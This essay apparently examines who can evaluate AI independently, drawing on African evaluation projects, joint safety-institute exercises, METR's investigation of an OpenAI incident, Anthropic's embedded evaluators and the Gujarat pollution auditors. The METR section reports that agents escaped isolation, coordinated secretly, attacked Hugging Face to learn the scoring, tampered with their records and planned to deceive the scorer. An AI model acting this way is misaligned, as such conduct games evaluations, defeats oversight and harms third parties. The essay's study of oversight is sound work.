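*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one organisation designs a test and another supplies what the test runs on. Its framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence.

They distinguish two kinds of power over a test. Design authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control over computing, data, funding and model access. The access question concerns the terms on which these resources are provided, such as how long they last and whether the provider can withdraw them. A test is adequate if it is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and continue working afterwards without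 needing anyone's approval.

The researchers searched for evaluations concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three people independently rated each project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
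|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual test by AI safety institutes | External | External | None |
| Georgia Tech medical test; Barcelona ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed |
| Kenya's part in a joint test of agents | Partly African | External | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language tests) | African | External | Partial |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM (language model) | African | Partly African | Partial |
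| Sunbird AI (speech recognition); SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | African | African | High |
| Critique of a medical benchmark; review of AI in universities | African | None used | Over their own analysis only |

Uhura shows how a team can control a test's design but little else. For Uhura, Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English tests into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several authors. The team published its results, but the companies could have ended its access at any time.

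More hardware wouldn't always have helped. In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries collected ultrasound scans, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis on one ordinary graphics card. The hospitals lacked the expertise and authority to evaluate the system themselves.

Design authority alone did not give African evaluators more than partial independence in any of the 12 projects. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They treated a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasted, but a company's free credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the company could withdraw them. This rule helps explain why Sunbird, which had a grant, rated higher than Lelapa, which had Microsoft credits, even though both kinds of support run out.

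The two teams with high independence also had an easier task, because neither had to ask a developer for access to a closed model. Sunbird trained the models it tested, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. Like Uhura, an assessor of a frontier system has to ask for that access, and buying more computers won't change that.

### Ten institutes in three joint exercises

Adan and colleagues then checked whether the same division appears among richer participants. They recorded what each of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The United States skipped the last exercise, so there are 29 records. The table counts only exercises in which an institute had a recorded role.

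| Institute | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | 3 of 3 exercises each | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States | 1 of 2 each | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| Korea | 1 of 2 | None | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | None | 1 of 2 |
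| Canada | None | None | None |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models and built its analysis tools. In the third exercise, on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its Moonshot platform and scored them by its own rules.

Moonshot is free to download, as were the two models that Singapore tested in ten languages in the second exercise. Kenya's staff still worked from answers that Singapore had produced. The licences did not prevent Kenya from running tests, but open software and open models were not enough to make it an institute that ran them.

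Canada didn't run any models either, so national poverty can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred to concentrate on languages and analysis. The published reports don't show whether they did, and may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Seven of the 29 records show no role because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders. The comparison also overlaps with the African one, since the 12 projects include Kenya's part in two of the exercises.

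Control over the scoring mattered to the results. In the third exercise, automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the judges. But control doesn't guarantee accuracy. Japan was one of the leaders of the second exercise, and the automated scorer still did worst in Japanese, with 18.9 percent disagreement.

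Adan and colleagues want each participant to receive model access and computing directly, lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring, and keep the right to reuse the tools and publish separately. They also want access to last several years, because an evaluator whose credits expire with the project can't retest a model after an update.

### METR's $400,000 in credits

METR has far more expertise and money than most of these teams, but it also relied on a developer when it investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to analyse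 the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, as is its policy, but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is about the price of an entire level 1 audit, and eight times what Arcadia Impact sought from donors to maintain Inspect Evals.

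The investigators needed the credits because there was too much material for people to read. Three of them had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and OpenAI raised its usual speed limit tenfold so they could finish.

OpenAI also decided much of what they could investigate:

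- It set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used similar message boards in training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. None covered how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.
- The investigators couldn't question the internal model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had shut its own researchers out of that model too.
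- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest.

METR stated that, apart from the removals it pointed out, OpenAI took out nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's selection of data affected what the investigators understood. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. When they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of which they already had. They did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they might have missed one of the main participants.

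The free credits created another problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. In a footnote quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the forum version of the report, METR describes an analysis agent that failed to make clear that another agent had acted maliciously. METR found no evidence that this failure was deliberate. A second analysis by a model from another developer would have been useful.

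METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a report could discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. By its own account, then, dependence on access influenced how it wrote the report, even without a fee. But METR still described agents that tampered with their own records and planned to deceive the scorer, and it told readers exactly which limits it had worked under. One critic in the forum discussion therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should call the report independent, on the grounds that METR's future access and free credits depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

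### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the Hugging Face attack when he called for slower AI development in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

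The argument for this is that outsiders otherwise see only what a company decides to show them. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). If the coding agent's developer ran its file test ten times and reported only the best run, an on-site evaluator could find the other nine.

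Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluators and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose sales if its evaluators' findings frightened those customers.

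In October, six METR employees also began working inside Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. How much the promise of no veto protects METR's freedom to publish depends on how narrowly Anthropic uses that power.

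Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's fees make financial dependence a concern. Donations fund METR, but its staff at Anthropic use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools. In Adan and colleagues' terms, METR may have design authority, but Anthropic holds nearly all the infrastructure authority.

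Critics also worry about social capture, in which evaluators go easy on people they know and like. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The essay argues that an accountant with ties that close to a client would have to give up the audit.

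The field is small, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to do this work. Accenture's staff may have fewer friends at Anthropic, but their employer has more money at stake. Anthropic could use both kinds of evaluator and compare their findings, as long as it lets them work separately.

The evaluators Amodei proposed would have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a CNBC report, quotes Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert who heads the University of Wyoming's law school. Government examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and in extreme cases close it, while the proposed evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill said they look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they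 see and can ignore their conclusions.

Hill also pointed out that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, and that after a crisis people often accuse them of having been too close to the banks. So legal power doesn't prevent social capture either. Regular rotation might help, and so might a second team that reads the evidence but never works in the company's offices.

In November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A law could stop a company from removing evaluators after a critical report. Legislators would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

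### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on those two decisions comes from chimneys. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and assigned about half of them at random to new rules:

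1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory couldn't choose.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the readings. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

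The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited factories in both groups, and these same firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the incentives made the difference. Factories under the new rules also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

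Because the researchers chose at random which factories came under the new rules, the rules must have caused these improvements. But the rules combined several changes, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from assigning auditors at random or from the back-checks. A scheme that copied only the central fund might achieve much less. California's ban on fees that depend on the result is even narrower, because the developer still chooses the assessor.

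The experiment also dealt with a simpler kind of failure, because the engineers could measure the same chimney a few days later and show that an auditor's number was wrong. A second assessor can rerun the coding agent's 400 items and expose a false score, but it can't measure how safe the agent is in every situation. Better incentives would discourage an assessor from hiding failures, but a hazard no assessor had thought of would remain untested.

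The auditors in Gujarat brought their own instruments, and the factories had to let them in. AI assessors often need the developer's model and sometimes its computing resources, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the audited company supplies those. The factories in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could punish them for high readings, so they had a reason to cut pollution once the readings became accurate.

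An AI scheme that copied the whole package would collect fees from every developer into a common fund, draw the assessor by lot, and pay it from that fund. A second laboratory would repeat perhaps 40 of the 400 items on the same version of the agent. Developers would have to give the chosen assessor a fixed amount of access and computing, and they couldn't withdraw it after a bad report. An assessor would then have less reason to worry, as METR did, about whether the company would invite it back.

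Assigning assessors by lot does little if only two or three organisations can test frontier models and all of them know the developers well. It would work better for ordinary commercial agents, which have many more makers and can be tested by less specialised assessors. A certification scheme for those agents could repeat the experiment by letting half the applicants choose their assessor, assigning assessors to the rest by lot, and having a second laboratory recheck a sample from both groups.
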